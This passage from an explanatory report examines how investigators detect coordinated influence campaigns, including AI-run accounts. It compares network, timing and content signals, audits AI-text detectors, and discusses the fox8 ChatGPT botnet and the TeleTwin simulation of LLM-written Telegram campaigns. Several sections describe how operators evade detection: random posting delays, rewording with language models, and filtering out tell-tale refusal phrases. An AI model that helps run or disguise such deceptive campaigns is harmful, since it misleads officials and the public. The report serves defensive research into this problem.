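| Each account's daily rhythm | 0.73 | 54% | 0.24 |
| The item's burst of popularity | 0.37 | 36% | 0.18 |

The new method's best single result was a median of 0.62, for re-posts of the same post under the model that preserves each account's active period. The highest median among the 20 methods in Iannucci and colleagues' 2025 comparison was 0.39, for accounts that used the same hashtags at about the same time. Averaged over all seven kinds of action, the new method scored 0.40, only slightly above that 0.39. The comparison is also inexact, because the new method received the true number of campaign accounts, while the older scores came from whichever group matched the campaign best. An investigator facing a new campaign would not know the number of accounts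 or which group matched best.

The detection limits predicted fairly well where the method would succeed. The median F1 was between 0.39 and 0.48 in the cases classed as easy, depending on the null model, and at most 0.04 in the hard and impossible cases. However, the researchers measured the signal from accounts they already knew to be in the campaign. An investigator who doesn't know the members can't calculate μ, so can't tell whether a failed search means that there is no campaign or that the campaign is too small to find.

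The simplest null models recovered the campaigns best, which is odd because they don't even account for sleep. Iannucci and colleagues suspect that the data explain this. Like the data used by Luceri and colleagues, they contain much longer records for campaign accounts than for ordinary ones. A gap of one hour is far more surprising between two accounts with three years of activity than between two with three days, so the method may partly be detecting the length of the record. Platforms may also have caught only the campaigns that made no effort to hide their timing. Either way, the scores probably overstate how well the method would detect an operator who uses random delays.

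### Dense groups that are not the campaign

Many detectors look for a dense group, a set of accounts with unusually strong links to each other, and treat finding one as evidence of coordination. Iannucci and colleagues tested this by shuffling the scores among the pairs of accounts 100 times and finding the densest group in each shuffled network. The densest group in the real network was nearly always denser than those in the shuffled ones, whether or not it was related to the campaign.

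Under the daily-rhythm model, the signal was too weak to detect in 51 cases, according to the formulas. The search still found a significantly dense group in 47 of them, but the group contained more campaign accounts than a random selection of the same size normally would in only 15. The shuffling test fails because it checks whether the scores are arranged at random, and in real data they never are, since people with the same habits and interests resemble each other.

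These groups were often more synchronised than the campaign itself. When the researchers pooled all kinds of action and selected as many accounts as the campaign had, the median precision was between 4% and 22%, depending on the null model. The selected accounts' average score was 1.5 to 3.8 times that of the real campaign accounts. Most came from the comparison group, which the dataset treats as ordinary users. Some may have been fans or activists organising openly, and a few may have belonged to campaigns the platform never found.

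## Content signals

Random delays can hide when the operator's accounts act, but their comments still have to make the operator's case, so an investigator can compare the comments. Two comments may be identical, share words and phrases, say the same thing in different words, or make the same argument. An operator can defeat comparisons of wording by rewording the comments. Comparisons of meaning or argument still work after rewording, but they also match comments from people who merely agree with each other.

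Searching for near-identical text worked well when humans wrote the messages. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* examined campaigns that faked grassroots support on several continents and found much the same patterns in all of them. The study's explanation is that people who post for money have no interest in the cause, so many put little effort into making their accounts differ. A language model can write 50 versions of a comment within minutes, so an operator who uses one no longer needs people to make that effort.

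### Shared words and phrases

Suppose the government receives these three comments on a draft pesticide rule:

- **A:** "The new rule would force small farms to close."
- **B:** "Family growers will go out of business if this regulation passes."
- **C:** "The new rule would help small farms to grow."

A simple measure of similarity divides the number of distinct words that two comments share by the number that appear in either. A and C share seven of 11 distinct words, which gives 7/11 = 0.64. The same calculation for pairs of neighbouring words, such as "small farms", gives 5/11 = 0.45. A and B share no words, so both scores are 0.

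These scores are the reverse of what you would want when looking for a campaign, because A and B make the same complaint while C disagrees with both. Word counts are still useful against a lazy operator who reuses wording. Two strangers will often both write "small farms" but rarely the same 12 words in a row, so a long shared phrase suggests a common source even if the rest of the comments differ.

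### Shared meaning

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents the meaning of a text, usually with several hundred numbers. A neural network produces it. Researchers train the network on pairs of texts, some that mean the same thing, such as a sentence and its rewording, and some that don't. They adjust the network until matching texts have similar vectors and the others have different ones. Matching texts often use different words, so counting words isn't enough. The network has to give "growers" and "farms" similar effects on the vector, and likewise "close" and "go out of business".

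Translations work the same way. If the training pairs include English sentences with their German translations, a German version of comment A will end up close to A, even though the two may not share a word.

Investigators then compare vectors by cosine similarity, the formula that compared accounts by the links they shared. Suppose, for illustration, that vectors had only three numbers. Let A be (0.9, 0.4, 0.1), B be (0.8, 0.5, 0.2) and a comment asking for a later deadline be (0.1, 0.2, 0.9):

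A and B: (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2) / (√0.98 × √0.93) = 0.98

A and the deadline comment: (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (√0.98 × √0.86) = 0.28

There is no natural score at which similarity becomes suspicious. *TeleTwin*, which simulates Telegram channels, counts a post as restating a campaign's message if the two have a similarity score of at least 0.80. In the experiment with ten campaign agents, organic accounts scored 0.61 to 0.64 with each other because everyone was discussing the same election, even though half of those accounts opposed the campaign. Comments on a single draft rule have even more in common, so an investigator needs to know how similar independent comments on that rule would be.

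Embeddings also tend to reflect a comment's topic more strongly than its position. Comment C would probably score as similar to A because both discuss how the rule would affect small farms.

### Shared arguments

To separate A from C, an investigator can have a language model read each comment and record its position, reasons, evidence and requested change. A would then match B but not C, since A and B both oppose the rule on the grounds that it would put small farms out of business.

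The operator can't easily avoid this comparison without weakening the campaign, because the campaign's purpose is to convey the argument to the official. But honest objectors share arguments too. Suppose 500 people independently object to a rule, and each gives three of 20 equally common reasons. There are 1,140 possible sets of three, so any two objectors have a 1 in 1,140 chance of choosing the same set. The 500 objectors form 124,750 pairs, so about 109 pairs would match by chance. In practice there would be more, because some reasons are much more popular than others.

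Unusual arguments are better evidence of coordination than common ones, just as a link to an obscure page is better evidence than a link to a front-page story. Shared mistakes can be better still. If five farmers quote the same wrong figure for the cost of a proposed rule, and no newspaper has printed it, they probably got it from the same place.

A mistake can also reveal who is behind a text. *Wie eine russische Propaganda-Kampagne an einem einzigen deutschen Wort scheiterte* (Januschewsky, 2026) describes a Russian campaign that used ChatGPT and a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute. Germans called their former three-party government the *Ampelkoalition*, or traffic-light coalition, but the campaign called it the "Svetofor-Koalition", from the Russian word for a traffic light. The word pointed to a Russian speaker, and it would also have linked any supposedly unrelated accounts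 that used it. An operator can prevent such mistakes by having someone who knows the language check the text.

### AI writing and coordination are separate questions

Even with a perfect detector of AI text, investigators would have trouble finding 50 agents among 10,000 accounts if many honest people also write with AI. Signs that AI wrote a comment, which investigators often look for, may therefore not lead them to the operator.

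They do on some websites. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long form AI slop* reports figures from Pangram, a company that makes a detector of AI text. Between April and June 2026, Pangram's browser extension scanned more than a million posts. Among those of 50 to 250 words, AI had written 30% on LinkedIn, 9% on X and 3% on Reddit. The sample consists of what users of the extension happened to read, so the percentages are rough. The table shows how a perfect detector would do in the consultation example if the same shares of organic commenters used AI:

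| Organic commenters who use AI | Organic accounts flagged | Operator's accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, as on Reddit | 299 | 50 | 14% |
| 9%, as on X | 896 | 50 | 5% |
| 30%, as on LinkedIn | 2,985 | 50 | 1.6% |

The detector makes no mistakes here. It correctly reports which comments AI wrote, but that is not what the official needs to know.

Proof of coordination doesn't show that AI was involved, and proof of both doesn't establish deception. A farmers' union might openly offer its members an AI tool for drafting letters, and the letters would be AI-written, coordinated and honest. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) looks for coordination across platforms and avoids claims about AI authorship, which it describes as "brittle".

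AI writing can also distort comparisons of content. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) found that AI text on social media tends to be more objective, formal and standardised than human text. Two strangers who use the same chatbot may therefore sound more alike than two who don't.

### The botnet that gave itself away

An investigator can answer the two questions with different evidence, as a Twitter botnet shows. ChatGPT used to refuse some requests with a stock reply that included the words "as an AI language model". In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 for this phrase and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it.

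The phrase alone was a poor detector. Yang and Menczer checked 100 of the accounts and judged that 76% probably belonged to people sharing or discussing ChatGPT's output. But some of the others repeatedly linked to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets. All three sites were registered within two days in February 2023 and shared an IP address. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 had linked to at least one of them. The researchers named this group fox8, after one of the sites.

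The phrase showed that a language model had written some of the tweets, and the links indicated that the accounts belonged together. The accounts' dense network of follows and their replies to each other supported this connection. The chance that one had replied to another was 0.2%, compared with 0.016% among the other accounts that had posted the phrase. Botometer, a widely used tool that scores Twitter accounts one at a time, identified almost none of the accounts in this network as bots.

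The phrase is a fragile clue because an operator can remove it with a simple filter. Refusals to write harmful or hateful content made up 81% of the 1,205 revealing tweets, and a downloaded model without safeguards would not produce these refusals. Yang and Menczer's search could also find only accounts that had posted the phrase at least once, so nobody knows how many others the same operator ran.

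### How well detectors of AI text work

Without such a slip, an investigator has to rely on a program that estimates from the wording whether AI wrote a text. Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, tested several of these programs on comments from 2019, when hardly anyone could have written one with AI. Almost every flag was therefore a false positive. These are the shares of 2019 comments that four detectors flagged in three Reddit communities:

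| Detector | r/Democrats | r/Republican | r/BlackPeopleTwitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 62% | 40% | 73% |
| Binoculars | 15% | 15% | 21% |
| Ghostbuster | 13% | 18% | 13% |
| RAIDAR | 18% | 11% | 9% |

The researchers had trained Ghostbuster and RAIDAR to flag only 1% of human text in their original test data. On real comments, the rate was about nine to 18 times higher. A low error rate on essays or news articles therefore doesn't guarantee a low error rate on comments in a public consultation.

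Dutta and colleagues conclude that the detectors are slightly biased against liberal comments and may disadvantage Black and LGBTQ+ people. The Reddit figures only partly support this. Ghostbuster flagged Republicans more often than Democrats, and RAIDAR flagged r/BlackPeopleTwitter least of all. The pattern is more consistent for comments on LGBTQ+ topics. Under CNN's YouTube videos, Ghostbuster flagged 28% of these comments, compared with 17% of comments overall, and RAIDAR flagged 21%, compared with 14%.

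**Short messages.** All of these comments had more than 50 tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers left out shorter ones because early tests on tweets produced even more false positives. Many consultation comments are only a sentence or two long, so the published rates may be too favourable.

**Edited text.** When Dutta and colleagues had language models paraphrase comments twice, the detectors identified the results as AI-generated with 99% confidence. The team did not test translation or rewording designed to fool a detector, and an operator could try both.

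**Non-native writers.** A detector may correctly flag a comment by someone who asked a chatbot to fix their English, but the flag doesn't show whether the opinion is sincere. The audit covered only English and did not compare native with non-native writers, so it doesn't show whether detectors make more mistakes on comments that non-native speakers write unaided.

Training detectors on social media posts helps them recognise AI-written ones. ADAPT Centre's *MultiSocial* (2025) describes a test of 17 detection methods on more than 470,000 posts in 22 languages, from platforms such as X, Telegram and WhatsApp. Detectors given extra training on such posts adapted well to them. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues had AI impersonate real users and trained a detector on pairs of human and AI messages. The detector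 recognised bots from their messages much better than existing models did, including on real data unlike its training data.

But training doesn't always bring large gains. When Dutta and colleagues retrained RAIDAR on human comments it had wrongly flagged, its false positive rate on CNN's 2019 comments fell only from 14% to 11%.

### Combining many weak results

An investigator doesn't have to judge an account by a single comment. Suppose a detector flags 60% of AI-written comments and 20% of human ones. That is too weak for judging one comment, but the difference becomes clearer as comments accumulate. An agent with 20 comments should have about 12 flags and a human about four. In the next table, all 9,950 organic accounts write without AI and the detector's errors are independent of each other:

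| Comments per account | Flags needed to suspect an account | Operator's accounts suspected | Organic accounts suspected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 1,990 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 3 | 24 | 271 | 8% |
| 20 | 9 | 47 | 100 | 32% |

With 20 comments per account, the same weak detector finds almost all of the operator's accounts and flags only 1% of the others. But under the operator's rota, each account comments only four times, and the detector misses half of them.

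The improvement depends on errors cancelling out, but a detector's errors on one person's writing often repeat. Someone who writes stiff, formal sentences will do so every time. In the extreme case, the detector always flags a fifth of human writers and never flags the rest. It would still flag 20% of human comments, but 1,990 organic accounts would have 20 flags out of 20, and more data would not clear them.

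Most cases lie in between, and the formula for correlated voices gives a rough idea of the loss. If the detector's errors on one person's comments correlate at 0.3, then 20 comments provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones, since 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) is about 3. Aggregation also can't distinguish campaign members from honest people who use AI for all their comments. The detector is right about these people each time, so combining its results makes it more certain that they use AI, but no more likely that they belong to a campaign.

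Yang and Menczer ran tweets from each account in the fox8 botnet and from a comparison group of humans through OpenAI's detector, which gave scores from 0 to 100, and averaged the scores for each account. The mean was 57.7 for the botnet's accounts and 48.6 for the humans. The best threshold, 52.7, gave an F1 of 0.84, but the researchers chose and tested it on the same sample, in which half the accounts were bots.

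The method failed outside that sample, flagging 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts (41%). The researchers inspected the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the false positives had posted only one or two very short tweets, and "thank you" and "amen" each scored above 60. At a 41% rate, the detector would flag about 4,100 organic accounts in the consultation example, so its precision could not exceed 1.2%.

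Detector results can also be aggregated by topic or time period. For example, a draft rule might receive 550 comments, including one from each of the operator's 50 accounts. The detector that flags 60% of AI comments and 20% of human ones should flag about 130 of them, compared with 110 if people had written them all. The total typically varies by about nine through chance, so the excess would be noticeable but not conclusive. If the operator places only five comments on each rule, the excess is two flags, which nobody would notice. Correlated errors matter here too, because a professional body whose members all write in the same formal style could raise the total more than the operator does.

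### Grimme's study of artificial campaigns

Earlier research suggested that comparing messages might not be enough to detect a campaign. In *Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches*, Pohl, Assenmacher and colleagues used GPT-Neo, a small, freely available language model, to create campaigns that blended into a real stream of messages. Detectors that group similar messages as they arrive failed to find them. In *Lost in Transformation*, Grimme, Pohl and colleagues then found that even unreliable classifiers of AI text could help reveal such campaigns when a lot of artificial content appeared at once.

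Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, which *PLOS ONE* published in November, combined classification with aggregation:

1. Grimme had a GPT model write artificial messages and placed them in real streams of social media posts.
2. Several detectors judged each message separately. The best was RoBERTa, a language model that researchers can train to sort texts into categories.
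3. Grimme then combined the judgements by user, by period of time and by topic, to look for "micro-campaigns", small concentrations of artificial messages.

The method recovered clear patterns in the synthetic campaigns. Grimme then applied it to data from the 2024 US presidential election. Posts that appeared to be AI-written became more common, and so did signs of coordination, which showed up whether the data was grouped by user, period or topic.

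The results on synthetic campaigns are firmer evidence, because Grimme knew which messages the model had written. But real campaigns may look different. Ng and Carley (2025) simulated a network of AI-run accounts and found that the accounts' language and connections differed from those of real bots and humans.

Nobody has a complete record of which election posts AI wrote. At least one AI-run network tried to influence that election, as *Digital Yard Signs* documents. The network had at least 686 accounts and produced more than 130,000 posts, or about 190 per account, which is plenty for a method that aggregates by user. But an increase in AI-generated posts could also come from ordinary supporters who had started using chatbots. If they all reacted to the same debate on the same evening, their posts would also cluster by time and topic, without any operator behind them.

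## How the signals compare in a controlled test

The studies of network, timing and content signals used different campaigns, so their scores don't show which signal works best. A fair comparison would run every detector on the same campaigns and check the results against a complete list of the accounts involved. Researchers almost never have such a list for a real campaign.

*Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey of the field, describes three ways of coping with this. One is to examine the accounts a detector has flagged and judge whether they look coordinated, but this can't reveal the accounts it missed. Another is to rely on lists that platforms publish after removing a campaign. As Silva and colleagues point out, these lists don't show which of the accounts worked with each other. They may also be incomplete. If a detector flagged exactly the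 operator's 50 accounts but the platform had found only 30 of them, the detector's precision would appear to be 60%, although it had made no mistakes.

The third option is for researchers to create the campaign themselves, so they know for certain who its members are. In October 2026, Antonakaki and Ioannidis did this in *TeleTwin*, first among real Telegram channels and then in a simulated copy of them.

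### Twenty invented campaigns among real channels

A Telegram channel is a feed that its owner writes and subscribers read. Channels can forward each other's posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public channels published in English and Russian between March and August 2025. About a fifth of the messages concerned the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran.

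The researchers then added invented channels to their copy of the data, without posting anything on Telegram. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, gave each invented channel the voice of a real one and wrote ten ordinary posts a day about the news as cover. In most campaigns, each channel also had four posts a day making the campaign's claim. The claims were fictional. Some were accusations that an invented relief group was diverting aid convoys, and others were vague rumours, such as that a new humanitarian corridor would open.

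The 20 configurations differed in wording, timing, number of channels, use of links and number of campaign posts. Most ran in a calm fortnight in July 2025, and a few ran in the fortnight from 13 June, when war broke out between Israel and Iran. The result for each configuration is the average of three versions, each generated with new text and different cover voices.

Five detectors searched for pairs of channels that behaved alike:

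- **Identical text:** the channels published the same text within an hour. Forwarded posts didn't count, because Telegram shows their source.
- **Shared links:** they posted the same web address within an hour.
- **Synchrony:** they posted in the same two-minute slots more often than their activity would predict.
- **Shared wording:** they used similar words and two-word phrases within six hours, with rare ones counting for more.
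- **Shared meaning:** they published posts within six hours whose sentence embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85.

The detectors turned these matches into scores in the same way. The tie between two channels is

tie = matching pairs of posts / √(posts by one channel × posts by the other)

and a channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. Without the division, large news channels had the highest scores, simply because they publish a lot about the same events. Two news channels with 2,000 posts each and 200 matching pairs have a tie of 0.1. A campaign channel with 14 posts a day publishes 196 in a fortnight. If two such channels match on their four campaign posts each day, they have 56 matching pairs and a tie of 56/196, or 0.29.

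### Results by detector

The next table gives the AUC for 12 of the 20 configurations. Each campaign had ten channels and four campaign posts per channel per day, unless the row lists different numbers. "Together" means the channels posted within five minutes of each other, and "spread" means they posted over six hours.

| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Synchrony | Shared wording | Shared meaning |
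|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text, together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copied text, spread | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread, with a common link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread, five channels | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
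| Reworded, spread, during the war | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| English and Russian, spread | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Each channel's own voice, spread | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread, vague rumour | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread, vague rumour, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Own voice, spread, vague rumour, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

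Identical text, shared links and synchrony each worked almost perfectly on campaigns that left that trace and were useless on the others. On reworded campaigns, identical text often scored well below 0.5, probably because these campaigns rarely repeated a text, while real news channels sometimes publish the same agency report word for word.

Shared wording held up better, but its AUC on reworded campaigns fell from 0.95 with 20 channels to 0.88 with ten and 0.63 with five. The scoring formula may explain part of the drop from ten to five, because each channel in a group of five has only four partners, so its fifth tie has to be with an outsider.

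Shared meaning had an AUC of 1.00 in all 18 configurations with four campaign posts a day. When an analyst looked at as many top-ranked channels as the campaign had members, at least 87% of those channels belonged to the campaign. Mixing English and Russian made no difference.

### An AUC of 0.94 with almost nothing in the top ten

In two configurations, each channel published only one campaign post per day. The shared-meaning signal still had an AUC of 0.94 when the channels reworded the rumour and 0.87 when each told it in its own voice. But on average, only one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the reworded campaign. For the own-voice campaign, the top-ten lists from the three versions included only one campaign channel in 30 places.

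Both results can be true because AUC compares the campaign with every organic channel, including the many that look nothing like it. With 195 organic channels, an AUC of 0.94 means that a campaign channel ranks, on average, above about 183 of them and below about 12. If those 12 fill the top of the list, the campaign's ten channels take places 13 to 22, and an analyst who reads only the first ten channels sees none of them.

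The researchers also measured average precision, which pays more attention to the top of the list. It takes the precision at the position of each campaign channel in the ranking and averages the results. For comparison, the table includes the value it would have if all the organic channels ranked above the campaign stood in one block at the top:

| | Reworded | Own voice |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.87 |
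| Organic channels above the average campaign channel | 12 | 25 |
| Average precision with those channels in one block | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Average precision measured | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Campaign channels in the top ten | 1 | 0.3 |

The measured values are close to the calculated ones, so the real rankings probably looked much like this, with some unusually similar organic channels ranked above most of the campaign.

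*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) warns that AUC can mislead when positive cases are rare. Average precision accounts for this rarity, because random guessing scores only the share of positive cases, here 10/205, or 0.05. On the quiet campaigns, shared meaning scored about four to six times as high as guessing, which is useful for narrowing a search but not for naming anyone.

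The scoring formula shows roughly why one campaign post a day was too few. If only the campaign posts match, a channel with ten cover posts and one campaign post a day has a tie of 1/11, or 0.09, with each partner. Five such ties give a score of 0.45. With four campaign posts a day, the score rises to 5 × 4/14, or 1.43. In a week of real data, the median organic channel scored 0.14 and a tenth scored 0.44 or more. A channel with one campaign post a day therefore scores about as high as the most similar tenth of organic channels, while a channel with four scores well above them.

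This calculation also partly addresses a possible flaw in the test. One model wrote all the cover posts from the same day's headlines, most of them from Russian state outlets, so the cover posts could have resembled each other and given the campaign away. A strong effect would have exposed the quiet campaigns too, because they had just as many cover posts. A weaker effect may still have raised the scores. In the own-voice campaigns, the model also left 3–6% of the campaign posts as exact copies instead of rewriting them, which may have made those campaigns easier to find by their wording.

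### Which organic channels the detectors flagged

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also set each detector's threshold to catch 80% of the campaign's channels, then counted the organic channels above it. For campaigns with four posts a day, the shared-meaning detector wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of the 195 organic channels, or fewer than one on average. For the own-voice campaign with one post a day, it wrongly flagged 16.6%. It therefore flagged about 32 organic channels along with eight campaign channels, a precision of roughly 20%.

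The researchers had sorted the channels by political perspective, and the errors were very uneven:

| Type of channel | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Alternative commentary on geopolitics | 30% |
| Collections of open-source reports on the conflicts | 29% |
| Aligned with Iran | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian and Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

Channels that relay the same news agencies or repeat the same government's messages publish many posts with the same meaning. The detector measures this similarity, so it can't distinguish one operator with ten channels from ten owners who each copy the news.

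A different detector, used in a different fortnight, flagged other communities. During the war, shared wording flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels, 56% of the channels that collect open-source reports and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. A community that one detector rarely flags may therefore be flagged often by another, and an error rate measured in a quiet month may not hold in a crisis. The percentages are rough, since there were only eight Israeli channels, each accounting for 12.5 percentage points. The researchers also assigned the political labels themselves, from channel descriptions and sample posts.

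### A simulated world where every detector failed

The second part of the study simulated the organic channels too. Qwen ran 100 of them, each with a profile based on the real channel's posts from March to May 2025. Every simulated hour, the model received recent posts from each channel's usual sources and chose what to write or forward. Another 20 channels, which belonged to governments and state media, repeated their real messages.

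The simulated posts reflected the news, but not very realistically. On the first day of the war, simulated posts about the conflict tripled, although no instruction mentioned a war. On the real channels, such posts rose more than tenfold. A simple program that compared sequences of letters could separate simulated posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96.

The researchers then added campaigns of ten channels with four campaign posts a day. The shared-meaning detector had identified such campaigns perfectly among real channels, but here its AUC was between 0.57 and 0.61 in six runs. The shared-wording detector did about as badly, and the other three detectors were at or below chance. At the threshold that caught 80% of the campaign, the shared-meaning detector also flagged between 62 and 72 of the 120 organic channels.

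The main reason was that the simulated channels were so alike. With no campaign present, the median organic channel had a shared-meaning score of 6.1, about 40 times the 0.14 in the real data. At 6.1, a channel's five strongest ties average 1.2 each, which is more than one matching pair per post. The real data had about one pair for every 36 posts. The campaign channels also wrote like everyone else, so their common message added little to their scores.

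The campaign was also more diluted, because its channels published an average of 45.5 cover posts a day instead of ten. That would lower the score from their campaign posts alone to 5 × 4/49.5, or 0.40, which is close to the 0.45 calculated for the quiet campaigns. Shared meaning still ranked the quiet campaigns fairly well among real channels, so dilution alone probably doesn't explain a fall to about 0.6, but the experiment didn't test the two causes separately.

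In four of the six runs, some organic channels could see the campaign's posts and began to repeat its claims in their own words. In each of the two runs with a reworded campaign, 15 organic channels did this, publishing 46 such posts in one run and 31 in the other. Most of these channels followed a campaign channel. In the two runs where no organic channel could see the campaign, none repeated its claims.

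In each run, the shared-meaning detector flagged 11 of the 15 channels that had repeated the claims (73%). It also flagged about half of those that had not. *TeleTwin* concludes that the channels a campaign persuades are among those most likely to look like its members. The reasoning is sound, but the evidence is weak, because with only 15 channels repeating the claims in each run, the difference between 73% and about half could easily be chance.

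### Whether real discussions will become this uniform

This uniformity is a known weakness of simulated people. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) reports that AI agents' responses vary 20 to 300 times less than humans' do. A test that uses AI agents to stand in for innocent people may therefore make a detector look far worse than it would be among real people.

It could also be an early warning, because people increasingly write with AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that nearly 25% of web pages contained AI-generated text by August 2026, although government and university sites had much less. People who post on social media also have a reason to write with AI. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost a million LinkedIn posts and found that the same author's posts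 drew more reactions and comments when AI had done more of the writing. Most of the difference was associated with the posts being longer and containing fewer links.

The best evidence that such tools make independent people sound alike comes from petitions, which resemble consultation comments. In 2023 the petition website Change.org introduced an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before it did so in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used the delay as a natural experiment. Access to the tool raised the average similarity between petitions by 23%, from 0.240 to 0.296. The researchers estimate that AI wrote more than half of the petitions by people who had access.

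The 23% increase and the factor of 40 are not directly comparable, because the petition study averaged all similarities while *TeleTwin* counted only pairs above 0.85. A small rise in an average can greatly increase the number of extreme values. If similarities between petitions followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, the 23% rise would multiply the share of pairs above 0.85 by almost five. Change.org also sent every request through one model with one hidden prompt, so people who use a variety of tools might converge less.

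Researchers dispute how much the answers of different language models converge. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put open-ended questions to 25 models and found that the most similar answers often came from different models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same question resemble each other anyway. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20–32% still exceeded the similarity of 0.8 that the earlier study treated as convergence. The same objection applies to comments on a single draft rule.

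### How far the results apply

The test covers one platform and two languages. It leaves out channels in Arabic, Hebrew and Persian, which carry much of the discussion of these conflicts. One model wrote the campaigns and played the simulated channels, and a different model might produce more varied text. The invented channels had only two weeks of history and didn't respond to detection, but real operators may use old accounts and change their methods.

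Telegram channels also provide far more material than the accounts in the consultation example. A campaign channel in the test published at least 11 posts a day, while each of the operator's accounts might comment four times a year. The campaign made up about 5% of the channels in most configurations, which is ten times the operator's share in the consultation. The same error rates would therefore give much lower precision in the consultation.

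Scores on real campaigns are lower and more variable. The best method that Silva and colleagues tried had an average AUC of 0.75, although it did not compare what the messages meant. Each invented campaign also repeated the same claim from every channel, which made its members unusually consistent.

The detectors that failed on reworded text are still useful, because the coordinated groups that Elmas and colleagues found on X relied on copied text and concentrated re-posting. But a search for copies can't find campaigns that don't copy, so we can't infer much from these findings about how many of those there were.

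### Network, timing and content signals side by side

The detectors fail for different reasons, so an investigator who finds nothing with one signal has grounds to try another. This table combines the results from *TeleTwin* with those of the earlier studies:

| Signal | Data it needs | What it catches | What weakens it | Usual innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Network:** shared links, hashtags, re-posts or choice of consultations | A record of which account acted on which item, with several actions per account | Accounts that repeatedly choose the same unusual items | Few actions per account, few items in common, or items that everyone uses | Shared interests, popular items and very active users |
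| **Timing:** actions close together | The exact time of each action, and several items on which the same accounts acted | Accounts that repeatedly act within minutes of each other | Posting times spread over hours or days, and small groups among many accounts | Daily routines, breaking news, newsletters and default timer settings |
| **Content:** identical or similar wording | The full text of the messages | Copied or lightly edited messages | Rewording, translation and small groups | Template letters, quotations and news agency reports |
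| **Content:** shared meaning | The full text, an embedding model, and independent messages on the same subject for comparison | Reworded or translated messages that a group repeats often | Few campaign messages, or a background in which everyone writes alike | Common opinions, the same news sources and the same chatbot |

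## False positives

All these signals also appear among people who have never been in contact. How much this matters depends mainly on how many organic accounts a detector has to search. The consultation example has 9,950 of them, so even a low error rate produces many false positives.

Suppose a detector has a recall of 80% and catches 40 of the operator's 50 accounts. If it also flags a share *f* of the organic accounts, then

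precision = 40 / (40 + 9,950 × f)

| Share of organic accounts flagged | Organic accounts flagged | Operator's accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 30 | 40 | 57% |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 29% |
| 16.6% | 1,652 | 40 | 2% |

*TeleTwin* reported the first rate for loud campaigns and the last for its hardest quiet one. Even at the lowest rate, three flags in seven are wrong. To reach a precision of 90%, the detector could flag only four or five organic accounts, or about one in 2,200. The table also applies only to consultations where there is an operator to find. In a consultation without one, an error rate of 0.3% would still produce about 30 flags, all wrong.

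### When everyone reacts to the same news

News triggers the network and timing signals because many people share the same article within the same hour. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) show in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* that this can badly mislead a detector. They trained a classifier to distinguish ten state-backed Twitter campaigns from four legitimate communities: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, security academics and a random set of users. It classified each group's combined activity rather than individual accounts.

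When the test data came from the same campaigns and communities as the training data, the classifier's precision was 98.5%. When both the campaigns and the communities were new, the best version had 60% precision and 88% recall. About a third of these test cases were campaigns, so the classifier must have flagged roughly 30% of the legitimate activity. When campaigns made up a ninth of the cases, precision was 28%.

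Vargas and colleagues then examined the ten days that the classifier most often got wrong. On three of them, politicians were reacting to an event: the 2019 State of the Union address, the president's declaration of a national emergency that month, and Remembrance Sunday in Britain. The classifier had mistaken elected representatives for a state-backed campaign. These errors occurred in an experiment, but a platform that acted on such flags would have silenced real people while they were responding to public events. The other seven days were fairly quiet, and the researchers found no event that explained the mistakes.

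Quiet periods help to rule out news as the cause of similar behavior, as they do with investors who trade together. People who have only the news in common should behave less alike in weeks without a big story, while an operator's accounts may keep choosing the same obscure consultations.

### People who organise openly

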